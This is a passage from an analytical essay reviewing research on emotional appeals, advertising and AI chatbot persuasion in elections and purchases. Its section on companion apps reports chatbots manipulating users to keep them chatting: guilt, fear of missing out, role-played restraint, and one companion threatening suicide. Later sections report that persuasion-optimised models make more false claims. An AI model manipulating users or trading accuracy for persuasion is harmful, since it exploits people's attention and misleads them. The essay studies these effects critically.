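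This doesn't refute Brader, who changed the music and pictures but kept the script fixed. Hewitt and colleagues compared finished ads that differed in many ways at once, nearly all made by professionals who had already chosen music to suit the words. Fear might make a particular script more persuasive without helping to predict which of two ads is better. But the archive is hard to reconcile with the view that emotion reliably sways voters, because dozens of campaigns used emotional appeals with no reliable effect.

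Still, it was common for an ad to be 50% more or less persuasive than average. Hewitt and colleagues calculate that choosing a good ad over a poor one could decide a close election if millions of people saw it, and they suggest that campaigns should spend more than a tenth of their media budget on testing ads. That favours whoever can afford both the testing and the airtime. It would also favour anyone who could produce and test many messages cheaply, even if they didn't know why the best ones worked.

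Effects measured outside the survey are smaller still. Coppock, Green and Porter (2022) showed digital ads for the Democrats more than 1.1 million times in randomly chosen areas and found only a slight effect on the party's vote share. In *AI chatbots can persuade voters*, Vargiu and Nai (2025) put the realistic effect of political advertising at less than one percentage point and compare the effect of chatbot conversations with that figure.

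### Football results and other irrelevant moods

The campaigns in all these studies were talking about politics. A stronger version of the first premise is that even a mood unrelated to the election can shift votes. In 2010 Andrew Healy, Neil Malhotra and Cecilia Mo reported evidence for this after comparing decades of American election results with college football results. When the local team won in the ten days before an election, they found, the party in office gained about 1.6 percentage points in the team's home county. Their explanation was that happy people are more content with things as they are, and give some of the credit to whoever is in charge.

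They backed this up with a survey of basketball fans during the 2009 college tournament, in which unexpected wins raised approval of President Obama. The effect shrank when the interviewer first made people aware of why they were in a good mood. This suggests that people can discount a feeling once they know where it came from, as Susser and colleagues assume in their account of manipulation.

Anthony Fowler and Pablo Montagnes reanalysed the football results in 2015 and concluded that the pattern was probably a coincidence. They reasoned that if football affected votes, the effect should be largest where people care most about it. Instead, the apparent effect was larger in counties with less interest in college football. It was just as strong in parts of the state far from the team's home and when the incumbent was not running again. Professional football, which is more popular, had no effect.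 Fowler and Montagnes did not allege misconduct. When enough researchers test enough possible influences on voters, some will find a striking pattern by chance.

Healy, Malhotra and Mo replied that a false positive has to be judged on all the evidence, including the basketball survey, not just the county results. Malhotra and Mo later worked with Matthew Graham and Gregory Huber on new replications, but in a 2023 exchange in *The Journal of Politics* the two sides still disagreed about how to interpret them. Experiments have not settled the question either. Ethan Busby and James Druckman had found with a colleague that the result of a college football final affected students' approval of the president, but when they repeated the study around another game, they replicated only part of that finding. If irrelevant moods do change votes, the effect is too small for researchers with decades of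 election returns to agree that it exists.

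## How emotional cues change what people buy

Sellers can test emotional cues more easily than campaigns can. A company can see who bought after receiving which letter, but ballots are secret, so a campaign never learns which leaflet won a particular vote. If the company also varies the price, it can work out how large a discount would have had the same effect as the cue.

### Loan letters in South Africa

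In *What's Advertising Content Worth?* (2010), Bertrand, Karlan and colleagues tested the effect of advertising content with a South African company that made small, expensive loans to the working poor. In September and October 2003, the company wrote to 53,194 former clients to offer them new loans. The median loan was 1,000 rand, about $150, or roughly a third of a typical borrower's monthly income. The company normally charged between 7.75% and 11.75% interest a month.

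The researchers randomly varied the interest rate in each letter, from 3.25% a month up to the client's usual rate, along with eight features of the content. Four letters in five had a photograph of a smiling, attractive person in the bottom corner, and half of those showed a woman. Other features included a table of one or four example loans, a suggested use for the money, and a raffle for mobile phones. Clients had to apply before a deadline, usually about four weeks away.

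Overall, 8.5% of clients applied. A woman's photograph brought in 0.57 percentage points more applications than a man's, or about six more per thousand letters. Lowering the monthly interest rate by one percentage point brought in 0.29 points more. Dividing the first effect by the second gives the rate cut that would have done as much as the photograph:

0.57 ÷ 0.29 ≈ 2 percentage points of monthly interest

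The average rate on offer was 7.9%, so the photograph had about the same effect as cutting the interest rate by a quarter. The equivalent cut is this large mainly because clients hardly responded to price. A cut that size would also have brought in only six more applications per thousand letters. The estimate is imprecise, and the true effect of the photograph could plausibly be anything from under one extra application per thousand to about eleven.

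Letters with no photograph did about as well as letters with a man's photograph, and the experiment was too small to show that a woman's photograph was better than none. Male clients responded clearly to the woman's photograph and female clients did not, but the difference between the two groups was small enough to be due to chance.

Most of the other features had no detectable effect on applications:

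- matching the race or sex of the person in the photograph to the client's
- comparing the offer with a competitor's higher rate, whether as money saved or as money lost
- advertising the raffle
- showing the interest rate in the table of examples
- calling the rate "special" or "low"
- saying that staff spoke the client's language, which the lender had been sure would work.

Besides the photograph, showing one example loan instead of four raised applications, as did not suggesting a use for the money. Neither is an emotional appeal. Bertrand and colleagues made thirteen comparisons, so they would have expected about one to look significant by chance. If none of the features affected applications, effects this large across all of them together would still appear about 7% of the time. The experiment could also reliably detect only effects at least as large as that of a 25% price cut, so the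 effects it found may be overestimates, as in Brader's study.

Hurrying people backfired. Giving clients two more weeks to apply raised applications by about 3 percentage points, five times the effect of the photograph.

It is unclear whether the photograph bypassed clients' reasoning. Together, the features meant to trigger a quick, intuitive response had more effect than those meant to make clients think, but the researchers call this evidence only suggestive, partly because some features could belong in either group. The photograph may also have conveyed information. Letters with a photograph were signed with the name of a real employee of the same sex and race as the person pictured, so clients might have expected to deal with that person. The researchers doubt this, since most clients already knew their branch. A passing feeling also seems unlikely to have lasted until a client applied,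 perhaps weeks later, although it could have led the client to keep the letter. The researchers found no sign that the letters' content attracted people who then failed to repay.

### Unrelated moods and identified victims

Psychologists have proposed that feelings might affect spending by carrying over from whatever caused them to the next decision. Lerner, Small and Loewenstein, in *Heart Strings and Purse Strings* (2004), made people feel disgusted or sad and then had them put a price on an unrelated object. People normally demand more to give up something they own than they would pay to get it, which economists call the endowment effect. Disgust lowered both prices and removed the gap between them. Sadness reversed the gap, because sad people would sell for less but pay more.

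If this is right, a seller who puts customers in a bad mood could gain or lose, depending on the mood. Later evidence supports the general idea better than these particular results. Masters, Lloyd and Starmer, in *Do emotional carryover effects carry over?* (2025), found that emotions from an unrelated source changed how people valued lotteries, and that the effect was stronger when the source was more like real life. But their experiment did not test whether sadness makes people pay more for ordinary goods. It also took place in a laboratory, where people made the decision soon after feeling the emotion. Outside the laboratory, researchers have struggled to establish that unrelated moods matter at all, as the dispute over football and votes showed.

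The other proposal is the identified-victim effect, in which people give more to help one identified person than to help many people described by statistics. Charities rely on this effect when they put a single named child on a leaflet. The usual explanation is that people feel sympathy for an individual but not for a statistic. *Sympathy and callousness* (Small, Loewenstein and Slovic, 2007) reported that telling people about this inconsistency made them give less to the individual and no more to the people described by statistics. Thinking about the inconsistency seemed to make them discount their sympathy without replacing it with anything.

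Two recent replications failed to find that people give more to identified victims. FORRT's *Sympathy and callousness*, a page on that study in an online atlas of replications, lists one attempt to repeat it, by Maier and colleagues (2024). They estimated that describing an identified victim instead of statistics explained 0.0% of the variation in giving, and at most 0.3%. Majumder, Tai and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting the impact of singularity on the Identified Victim Effect*, repeated another well-known experiment with 2,003 Americans. According to FORRT's *The "identified victim" effect*, people were no more willing to contribute for a single identified victim than for a single unidentified one. Sympathy may still raise money, but charities have less reason than they thought to believe that showing donors a victim's name and face will increase giving.

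### What advertising adds to sales

Much advertising relies on emotional cues, so its weak effect on sales suggests that these cues don't reliably make people buy. In *TV Advertising Effectiveness and Profitability*, Shapiro, Hitsch and Tuchman (2021) estimated the advertising elasticity of sales for 288 brands, which is the percentage by which sales rise when television advertising rises by 1%. The elasticities were much smaller than those in earlier research, and a sizable share were negative or too small to distinguish from zero. The researchers calculate that the last dollar spent on advertising lost money for more than 80% of brands, and that only a third of brands earned back their total advertising spending.

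These figures don't isolate the effect of emotion, and some ads could be very effective even if the average effect is small. But if a whole ad has only a small effect on sales, its music is unlikely to have a large one, unless the ad would drive customers away without the music. Such ads are probably rare.

Publication bias, the selective publishing that Coppock and colleagues warned about, is probably part of the reason earlier estimates were larger. In their earlier draft, *Generalizable and Robust TV Advertising Effects* (2019), Shapiro, Hitsch and Tuchman raise the same concern about published case studies of advertising. Publication bias could also affect laboratory studies of emotion.

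Other reasons have to do with the laboratory itself. Participants have to look at the message, and they usually decide within minutes, before the feeling fades. They are often choosing something unfamiliar that they don't much want, so even a slight feeling may change their choice. The South African clients, by contrast, had borrowed from the same lender four times on average and knew whether they needed money.

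### Goodbyes on companion apps

A chatbot can produce an emotional cue while a person is making a decision and already paying attention. Companion apps such as Replika and Character.ai offer chatbots as friends or romantic partners. They make money from subscriptions, in-app purchases and advertising, so most of them gain when users stay longer.

De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025), in *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, examined how companion apps respond when a user says goodbye. They had OpenAI's GPT-4o play the user on six apps, exchange four messages with a companion and then say it was leaving. They collected 200 replies from each app. On five of the apps, 37.4% of replies used at least one emotionally manipulative tactic, and the share ranged from 13.5% on Chai to 59% on PolyBuzz. The sixth, a wellness app called Flourish, produced no manipulative replies.

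Of the 1,000 replies from the five apps, 128 suggested that the user was leaving too soon, and 79 implied that leaving would hurt the companion. Another 58 used fear of missing out by hinting at something the user would want to see or hear. The rest of the manipulative replies pressed for an answer, ignored the goodbye or described holding the user back. The count doesn't establish that anyone designed the apps to do this, because a model could also pick up clinginess from the romantic fiction in its training data. Still, Flourish shows that a company can avoid such replies.

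De Freitas and colleagues had 1,161 American adults chat for 15 minutes with Jessie, a companion they had built, and then say goodbye. Jessie answered with either a neutral farewell or one of five manipulative replies taken from the apps, chosen at random. Participants could leave at once or keep chatting for up to ten minutes. In a separate experiment, 1,137 people read one of these replies and rated, among other things, how likely they would be to stop using an app that sent it. An asterisk in the table marks ratings that differed significantly from the rating for the neutral farewell.

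| Reply to the goodbye | Average stay afterwards, in seconds | Messages sent afterwards | Intention to stop using the app, 0 to 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral farewell | 16 | 0.2 | 46 |
| "You're leaving already?" | 43 | 1.0 | 48 |
| The companion needs the user | 42 | 0.9 | 70* |
| Pressure to answer a question | 55 | 1.5 | 60* |
| Fear of missing out | 98 | 3.6 | 43 |
| The companion grabs the user's arm | 63 | 1.6 | 74* |

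All five manipulative replies kept people longer than the neutral one. According to the paper's abstract, engagement increased by up to fourteen times, but time spent rose at most about sixfold, from 16 seconds to 98. No one in the experiment bought anything, and the researchers did not check whether people came back the next day.

The appeals to guilt did not seem to work through guilt. When the researchers compared people's reported feelings with their behavior, neither guilt nor enjoyment explained any of the extra engagement. Angrier people sent more messages but did not stay longer, probably because they were telling the chatbot off. Among people who wrote back after the companion role-played grabbing their arm, a third reacted with discomfort or hostility, while many others were polite. Across all five tactics, three-quarters of those who wrote back repeated that they were leaving.

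Fear of missing out worked best, although the tactic was barely an emotional appeal. In this experiment, the companion said it wanted to say one more thing before the user left. Everyone in the researchers' sample who wrote back to this message showed curiosity, which is a reasonable response to an unfinished conversation. In a further experiment with 1,160 people, the same message worked equally well after five minutes of chat and after fifteen, and it raised curiosity without making the conversation more enjoyable. People rated it as more manipulative than a neutral farewell but were no more inclined to give up the app. A company that tested its chatbot's replies for time spent and customers lost would therefore tend to keep this tactic and drop the needy and threatening ones.

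Later studies looked at more apps and at real users but did not repeat the experiment. In *Playing Games with My Heart*, Rauh, Blankvoort and colleagues (2026) went through five popular companion apps step by step and found that all of them had designs that served the company at the user's expense. On one, HiWaifu, closing a chat always brought up a prompt to talk to similar characters. In *Breaking Up is Hard to Do*, Chen and Hiniker (2026) interviewed 16 people who had been in romantic relationships with AI companions as young adults, most of whom also shared parts of their chats. The companions coaxed users into staying and claimed to need their care, and one threatened suicide when its user suggested ending the relationship. These accounts confirm that the tactics reach real users, but the group is too small to show how often.

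*Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (2026) gives some idea of what happens over longer periods. It found that after a message expressing romantic interest, from either the user or the chatbot, conversations went on more than twice as long as they otherwise did. But this is only a correlation, and people who are enjoying a long conversation may be more likely to turn romantic.

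### How voting differs from buying

A cue that sells loans could easily have no effect in a general election, where most voters already have a party. The South African clients may have had doubts about borrowing, but they did not belong to a side that opposed it. Shoppers can be loyal to a brand too, but few of them think the country will suffer if their neighbours buy a different one. Kalla and Broockman's estimate that campaign contact has zero effect comes from general elections, where party loyalty is strongest.

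Voters also hear from the other side. A frightening campaign ad may run just before an opponent's reply, whereas nobody urged people to go when Jessie asked them to stay. Brands that advertise on television also compete with one another, so their small returns are a better guide to campaigning than the goodbye experiment is.

A campaign also needs an emotional cue's effect to last until election day, whereas a companion app needs to hold someone's attention only for the next few seconds. In the Philippines, the stickers that seemed to help candidates on the doorstep had lost them votes by the time people voted. The loan letters are the closest match to a campaign mailing because clients had weeks to act. The photograph's effect in those letters was about as small as the effects of the turnout mailings in Mississippi and Florida.

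Finally, a borrower gets money, while a voter gets almost nothing from her own vote, because it will hardly ever decide the result. A campaign therefore can't rely on her wanting something now, as a seller can. But having so little at stake could also make voters easier to sway. Someone about to borrow at 8% a month has good reason to check the sums, and will soon find out if the loan was a mistake. A voter who acts on a misplaced fear is no worse off for it herself and may never learn that it was misplaced.

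## How persuasive language models are in political conversation

An advert or a loan letter is the same for everyone who receives it, whereas a chatbot can respond to each person's doubts. Even so, early research found language models about as persuasive as people. Hölbling, Maier and Feuerriegel (2025), in *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models*, pooled seven studies with 17,422 participants and found a difference of 0.02 standard deviations between the two, too small to tell from zero. *Can AI Generate Useful Messages for Smoking Cessation Campaigns?* cites an older analysis of 121 experiments, in which AI and human communicators were also equally good at changing attitudes. But more than half of the results that Hölbling and colleagues pooled came from single short texts, most of them by GPT-3 or GPT-3.5, and some participants only judged how effective a message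 seemed. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, in *The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI*, tested live conversation with a newer model, GPT-4.5. It shifted British adults' opinions by 10.5 points on a scale from 0 to 100, compared with 6.9 points for a 200-word message written by the same model.

### Chatbots in three national elections

In *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues*, Lin, Czarnek and colleagues (2025) had 2,306 Americans talk to a chatbot that argued for either Kamala Harris or Donald Trump before the 2024 US presidential election. Participants first placed themselves on a scale from 0 (strong support for Harris) to 100 (strong support for Trump) and wrote about the policy or personal quality that mattered most to their vote. The chatbot received these answers and could search the web before replying. After three rounds of messages,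 participants placed themselves on the scale again.

People who talked to the pro-Trump chatbot ended up 2.9 points closer to Trump than people who talked to the pro-Harris one. The gap was roughly twice as large when the conversation was about policy rather than character. When the researchers ran similar experiments before the 2025 elections in Canada and Poland, the gap was about 10 points.

The table shows the gaps between people who talked to opposing chatbots. Preference is in points on the 0 to 100 scale, and stated votes are in percentage points.

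| | United States | Canada | Poland |
|---|---|---|---|
| Candidates | Harris, Trump | Carney, Poilievre | Trzaskowski, Nawrocki |
| Participants | 2,306 | 1,530 | 2,118 |
| Gap in preference | 2.9 | 10.0 | 9.9 |
| Gap in preference when chatbots had to avoid facts | not tested | 4.2 | 2.2 |
| Gap in stated votes for Harris, Carney or Trzaskowski | 3.1 | 8.4 | 9.5 |
| Gap in stated votes for Trump, Poilievre or Nawrocki | 2.2 | 9.8 | 6.3 |

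Everyone in these three experiments talked to a persuasive chatbot, so the gaps measure how far apart two opposing chatbots can pull people. If both were equally persuasive, each moved people by about 1.5 points in the United States and 5 in Canada and Poland. Halving the American gaps in stated votes in the same way gives 1 to 1.5 percentage points per chatbot, compared with 0.8 for the average ad that Hewitt and colleagues studied in the 2020 presidential race. This advantage over advertising is much smaller than one would expect from the Canadian and Polish figures.

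Most Americans had probably made up their minds about Trump long before. The same researchers found a much larger effect on a less familiar question, a Massachusetts ballot measure to legalise psychedelic drugs. Among 99 strong opponents, those who talked to a chatbot that argued for the measure ended up 15 points more supportive than those who talked to a control chatbot. With so few people, the true figure could be anywhere from 6 to 24 points. Kalla and Broockman found that human campaigners also do better on ballot measures than in contests between parties.

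Stated votes in these experiments shifted by about as much as positions on the scale, though people can move along a scale without changing their vote. The American chatbots also made their candidate's existing supporters slightly more likely to say they would turn out. But people stated these intentions right after the conversation, and the stickers in the Philippines show how misleading such answers can be.

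In Canada and Poland, the researchers told some of the chatbots to argue without facts or evidence. This cut their effect on preference by more than half in Canada and by more than three-quarters in Poland.

Nature Asia's *Artificial intelligence* (2025), a press release about the research, states that participants knew the AI would try to persuade them. But in the American experiment, at least, the researchers told participants beforehand that the AI was neutral, and explained its instructions only at the end. The persuasion was therefore closer to covert than overt, although three messages praising Trump would have made it fairly obvious which candidate the chatbot was promoting.

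### What makes a model more persuasive

Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues tested which features of a model most affect how persuasive it is. In three experiments, 76,977 British adults talked with one of 19 models about one of 707 political issues. The models ranged from very small ones that anyone can download to GPT-4.5 and Grok 3, which were among the most advanced in May 2025. Each model argued for a position the researchers had assigned, and a control group had no persuasive conversation.

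The researchers tried two ways of training models to persuade. One was to train a model further on the 9,000 most persuasive conversations from the first experiment so that it would imitate them, which made almost no difference. The other used a reward model, a second model trained on 56,283 conversations to predict how far a reply would shift someone's opinion. At each turn, the chatbot drafted at least twelve replies, and the system sent the one with the highest predicted shift. Campaigns similarly test ads before airing them, but they can't do this for an individual voter in the middle of a conversation.

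| Change | Comparison | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|
| Larger model | ten times as much computing power in training | 1.6 |
| Personal data | with and without information about the user | 0.4 |
| Instructions | "use facts and evidence" against "be persuasive", in paraphrase | 2.3 |
| Imitating successful conversations | downloadable models, with and without | 0.3 (could be chance) |
| Reward model | downloadable models, with and without | 2.3 |
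| Reward model | companies' own finished models, with and without | 0.6 |
| A developer's own update | GPT-4o of March 2025 against August 2024 | 3.5 |

Using ten times the computing power is very expensive, but it increased persuasiveness less than changing the model's instructions, which is free. The largest gain came from OpenAI's update to GPT-4o. The researchers believe that the two versions were the same size and differed only in their post-training, but outsiders don't know what OpenAI changed. A company could therefore make a widely used model considerably more persuasive without announcing it, and perhaps without intending to.

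Smaller organisations could also build persuasive models. With the reward model, a version of Meta's Llama small enough to run on a laptop became at least as persuasive as the GPT-4o of August 2024. Restrictions that large companies build into their own models would not stop anyone from doing this. In Scientific American, the cognitive scientist Stephan Lewandowsky, who was not involved in the research, asked how anyone could detect that a model's makers had designed it around an anti-democratic ideology.

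The changes that made models more persuasive also led them to make more factual claims. The March 2025 version of GPT-4o made more than 25 checkable claims per conversation when told to use facts, compared with fewer than 10 under other instructions. Across the eight sets of instructions tested, each additional claim was associated with a further shift of about 0.3 points. The number of claims accounted for 44% of the differences in persuasiveness among all conditions, and 75% among those that used companies' finished models. The researchers assigned the instructions at random, but not the number of claims, so something else about fact-filled conversations could explain part of the effect.

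Participants had to stay for only two exchanges to earn their fee, but on average they stayed for seven, or about nine minutes. This suggests that they found the conversations interesting, and it partly answers the objection that they kept talking only because they were paid. But they had already agreed to take part in a study and set aside time for it. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues consider this perhaps the most important limit on their results, because long conversations full of information are the most persuasive and may be the hardest to have with people who aren't in a survey.

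### Why personal data adds little

Many people have feared messages tailored to each voter since the consultancy Cambridge Analytica's claims about the 2016 Brexit referendum and US election. Some early experiments with language models supported this fear. In *The potential of generative AI for personalized persuasion at scale* (2024), people rated AI-written political messages as more persuasive when the messages matched their ideology, and were willing to donate slightly more to the politicians who used them. But people can find a message persuasive because they already agree with it.

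Experiments that measured changes of opinion found smaller effects. In *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI*, Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2025) reported that neither customising messages for the reader nor making them interactive was clearly more persuasive than a generic message. The result for interactive messages conflicts with the much larger British experiments, which found an advantage for conversation.

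Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues gave models personal data in three ways. They put each participant's initial opinion and reasons into the instructions, trained models on conversations labelled with facts such as age and party, and gave the same information to the reward model. On average, personal data added 0.4 points to an effect of 8.5 points, and no method added more than one point. In Poland, Lin and colleagues found no clear loss of persuasion when they withheld participants' answers from the chatbot, but that test was too small to rule out a loss of several points.

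Personalisation can help only if different people respond to different arguments, so a campaign gains little from it if nearly everyone shifts in the same direction on hearing the same facts. Even without a profile, a chatbot can respond to what a voter tells it during the conversation, such as that she is worried about her rent. These experiments therefore show what a personal profile adds to a conversation, but they don't show that responding to the individual is useless.

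### Why the most persuasive models were less accurate

Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues used a search-enabled model to fact-check 466,769 claims from the conversations in their study. The model rated 81% of the claims more accurate than not, and its scores agreed closely with those of professional fact-checkers on a sample.

Most of the changes that made models more persuasive also made them less accurate. Under other instructions, 78% of the claims made by the March 2025 version of GPT-4o were accurate, but only 62% were when the researchers told it to use facts. The same instruction lowered GPT-4.5's accuracy from 70% to 56% in one experiment and from 82% to 72% in another. OpenAI's update, which had made GPT-4o 3.5 points more persuasive, lowered its share of accurate claims by 13 percentage points. The reward model lowered accuracy by only about 2 points.

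The researchers found no support for one explanation, that falsehoods persuade better than truths because a model can invent whatever evidence suits its argument. When they told one model to make things up, it made slightly more false claims but became no more persuasive. Across all the conditions, false claims also gave no extra advantage once the researchers allowed for the total number of claims. David Rand, who worked on both this research and the election experiments, told Science News in *Chatbots spewing facts, and falsehoods, can sway voters*, "It's not like lies are more compelling than truth".

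The errors are more likely a by-product of volume. A model that has to produce 25 facts about housing policy in nine minutes probably runs out of facts it can state reliably and starts giving ones it is less likely to get right. However, the test of deliberate invention was weak, because the instruction raised the share of false claims by only 2.5 percentage points. An increase that small would hardly have shown up in people's opinions even if false claims were more persuasive.

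Persuasion and accuracy don't always conflict. Training models to imitate successful conversations made them 5 points more accurate without making them less persuasive, and among models that the researchers had trained in the same way, larger ones were both more accurate and more persuasive. The conflict was worst when the model, instructions and training were all chosen to maximize persuasion. The researchers estimate that this combination could shift opinions by 15.9 points on average, and by 26.1 points among people who initially disagreed. About 30% of the claims in such conversations would be inaccurate, compared with 16% in an average one.

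In the election experiments, chatbots that supported the right-wing candidate made more inaccurate claims in all three countries, even though the researchers had told every chatbot to stick to facts. In the United States, the pro-Trump chatbot's first message scored about 35 points lower than the pro-Harris chatbot's on a 0-to-100 accuracy scale. By the last message, the gap was under 10 points. Vargiu and Nai suggest that the models reproduce imbalances in what they have learned.

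The size of the American gap should be treated with some caution because an AI model gave the scores. Lin and colleagues print examples in which it gave 0 out of 100 to passages praising Harris's transparency and to passages praising Trump's integrity. Those passages are mostly opinion, and the scoring model marked them down partly for bias. Some of the gap may therefore exist because it penalized bias more readily on one side, although the finding held across countries and models.

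### Elite debaters against AI

If models persuade people by supplying facts quickly, they should out-persuade even very skilled humans, who can't type as fast. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, tested this for the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, in four experiments with 6,923 people and 18,978 conversations. In the first three, participants exchanged typed messages about one of ten British policy questions without being told whether their partner was a human or an AI model.

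The human persuaders were 56 debaters who had all reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition, including four world champions. They chose the ten positions themselves, spent about eight paid hours on research, and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. The table shows how much each group shifted opinions, relative to a non-political chat.

| Persuaders | Preparation | Shift in points |
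|---|---|---|
| 132 ordinary people | none | 4.7 |
| 19 professional canvassers | had the topics a week ahead | 6.9 |
| 87 top performers from a persuasion tournament | about 13 earlier conversations | 7.2 |
| 56 elite debaters | about 8 hours of research, 5 practice conversations | 8.3 |
| 43 of the debaters after coaching | about 8 more hours | 9.7 |
| AI models | instructions to use facts | about 12.9 |

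AI led the debaters by 4.6 points, and even the best human persuader, one of the coached debaters, trailed it by an estimated 4 points. Among participants who initially opposed a position, 48% supported it after talking to AI, compared with 24% to 34% across the groups of human persuaders.

The coaching let debaters practise against the AI, read its instructions and see how far each of their own past conversations had moved the other person. They could also look up what the AI would have written at any point. Afterwards they made about half as many claims again, but they were only 1.0 point more persuasive, which could be chance. Their deficit shrank from 6.0 points to 4.1, when the researchers compared them each time with the AI in the same experiment. (The lead of 4.6 points is smaller because it uses the AI's average across three experiments.)

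Limiting the AI reduced its lead over human debaters much more than improving the debaters did. Debaters wrote replies of 54 words and took about 95 seconds over each, while the AI wrote 294 words almost instantly. When the researchers held the AI to about the debaters' length and speed, its lead over the coached debaters fell to 0.0 points, with a plausible range of about 1.7 points either way. The restricted AI made about 12 claims per conversation instead of 37, and participants said they learned less from it and found its arguments weaker.

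This is better evidence that volume matters than the earlier correlations, because the researchers assigned the restriction at random. But it doesn't separate length from speed, and a rapid stream of long messages may also leave people less time to think of objections. Judging by the figures for coaching, the coached debaters made fewer than five claims per conversation. The restricted AI made more than twice as many but was only as persuasive as they were, so the number of claims can't be the whole explanation, and skilled people seem to persuade more with each claim.

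The rules of the experiment also favoured the AI somewhat. The debaters couldn't start typing until the other person's message arrived. Nobody could paste text, so they couldn't use prepared passages, whereas a campaign could give its volunteers ready-made answers. Debaters and canvassers also learned to persuade people by speaking, often face to face, and the experiment provides little evidence of how a chatbot would compare with a good canvasser on the doorstep, or with a friend.

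### Donations to Save the Children

The fourth experiment measured donations because changing a survey answer costs participants nothing. Earlier research on petitions and donations had found that the conversations that changed opinions most were not always the best at getting people to act. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues therefore recruited 18 canvassers from AppcoUK, a fundraising firm that had raised more than £800,000 for Save the Children, and compared them with Claude Opus 4.6. The researchers told the model to give concrete facts about what a donation achieves. After a typed conversation, 2,888 participants, including a control group, decided how much of a £1 bonus to give to the charity.

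Compared with the control group, people who talked to a canvasser gave 6.6 pence more on average, and people who talked to the AI gave 21.3 pence more. More people gave something after talking to the AI, but most of its advantage came from larger gifts. The researchers describe the AI as more than three times as effective, but that ratio is very uncertain because the canvassers' effect could plausibly have been anything from 1.5 to 11.6 pence.

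This shows that AI can change what people do with small sums of money, not just what they say. Participants had only just received the £1, and giving it away took no effort. Someone who gives up 21 pence of a bonus might not set up a monthly payment from her own account, let alone abandon her party.

### How long the effects last

Most of these figures come from questions that people answered within minutes, but where researchers followed up later, some of the effect remained. According to Vargiu and Nai, about a third of it remained a month after the American election experiment. Among the British participants who had talked to GPT-4o, between 36% and 42% of the effect remained after a month.

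Lin and colleagues' estimate is the less direct of the two. They calculated it from how well each person's immediate change predicted their change a month later, which assumes that a shift caused by the chatbot is as lasting as one the person would have made anyway.

The longest follow-up is from September 2026, when Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues recontacted the participants in their experiments. In the three experiments on opinions, 2,782 people, about two-thirds of the total, answered the same questions five to ten months after their conversations. The AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect from 7.3 points to 0.4, which is indistinguishable from zero. Participants in the donation experiment received another £1 after about four and a half months, and by then neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on what they gave.

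The effect lasted for months, so people did change their minds and weren't just being polite to the researchers. But if a campaign held these conversations in January, little of the effect would remain by an autumn election. The campaign would do better to repeat the conversations, or to hold them in the last few weeks before the vote, when most voters have already heard the main arguments. Nobody knows whether repeating the conversations increases the effect, because these experiments didn't test it.

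### Which models persuade best

Chen, Kalla and Le (2026), in *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, compared seven models from four companies in two experiments with 19,145 people. The issues were a $15 minimum wage and lower college fees for illegal immigrants. In the second experiment, in November 2025, each chatbot argued against the participant's view. Some chatbots were simply told to persuade, and others were told to use facts, the instruction that had worked best in Britain. The table shows how many more people in a hundred sided with the chatbot than in a group that had no such conversation.

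| Model | Plain instructions | Instructions to use facts | Both together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 17.4 | 20.3 | 18.7 |
| GPT-5 | 20.4 | 11.0 | 15.6 |
| Gemini 3 | 15.9 | 13.6 | 14.7 |
| Grok 4 | 10.4 | 13.7 | 11.8 |

Claude came first overall and Grok last. Claude Opus 4.6 was also consistently the best model in the British experiments with debaters and canvassers. But the averages in the last column are imprecise, because effects varied widely between subjects and sides. The ranking also depends on the instructions, and GPT-5 did better than Claude when they were plain.

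The drop for GPT-5 is hard to reconcile with the view that more facts always persuade better. An older model, GPT-4.1, also became less persuasive with the same instructions. Chen and colleagues examined individual conversations and found that chatbots that cited more sources and numbers did not shift opinions further. They also question the test in Canada and Poland, since a model that has to avoid facts may simply argue badly. The British experiments covered far more issues and models, so their result is probably the better general guide, but it doesn't hold for every model.

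The first of the two experiments also showed some participants a real form of campaigning, a video of 30 to 60 seconds in which a person argued for the lower college fees. The video raised support by 13.5 percentage points, while the chatbots raised it by 20.3 on average. The chatbots had the advantage of a conversation that typically lasted seven exchanges. If campaign videos had an effect of 13.5 points in ordinary life, they would transform politics. Results from surveys like this one must therefore greatly overstate what happens outside them, even allowing for the difference between opinions on an issue and votes for a party.

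Chen and colleagues believe models have become more persuasive because they have become more capable in general. An earlier study by some of the same researchers found older versions of Claude no more persuasive than campaign ads. But the newer models also had different post-training, which alone could explain the improvement.

None of these experiments includes Claude Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra or Gemini 4, the strongest models available to the public in December 2026. The most recent models that researchers have compared with human experts in this way are Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Grok 4.20. The newer models may be more persuasive, but their results in mathematics or programming are a poor guide to how much. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues found no reliable link between size and persuasiveness among companies' finished models, and a single OpenAI update to GPT-4o made more difference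 than they would expect from a hundredfold increase in computing power.

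## Whether chatbots persuade through emotion or through facts

A chatbot that shifts opinions by 13 points in 15 minutes might do so through emotion, by frightening people, flattering them or making them feel guilty. It might instead make more claims than they can check or answer. The third premise of the argument about elections, that chatbots bypass people's reasoning, sounds more plausible if they work through emotion, although too many claims can also leave people little chance to think.

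If chatbots persuade through emotion, a model told to stir feelings should be more persuasive than one told to give evidence, and a chatbot that has to avoid facts should be almost as persuasive as one that can use them. If they persuade through the number of claims they make, persuasion should rise with that number, people who change their minds should say they learned a lot, and a chatbot limited to short, slow replies should lose its advantage.

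### Facts and changes of opinion

Studies that measure opinions mostly suggest that chatbots persuade more through facts than through emotion. Chatbots in Canada and Poland lost more than half their effect when they had to avoid facts. An AI lost its lead over elite debaters when it had to write as briefly and slowly as they did. British experiments with 19 models tested eight strategies, and the instruction to use facts worked best. AISI, the UK's AI Security Institute, lists storytelling among the others. Lin and colleagues concluded that their election chatbots relied on relevant facts and evidence rather than sophisticated psychological techniques, according to the abstract reprinted in *AI political persuasion papers in Nature+Science*.

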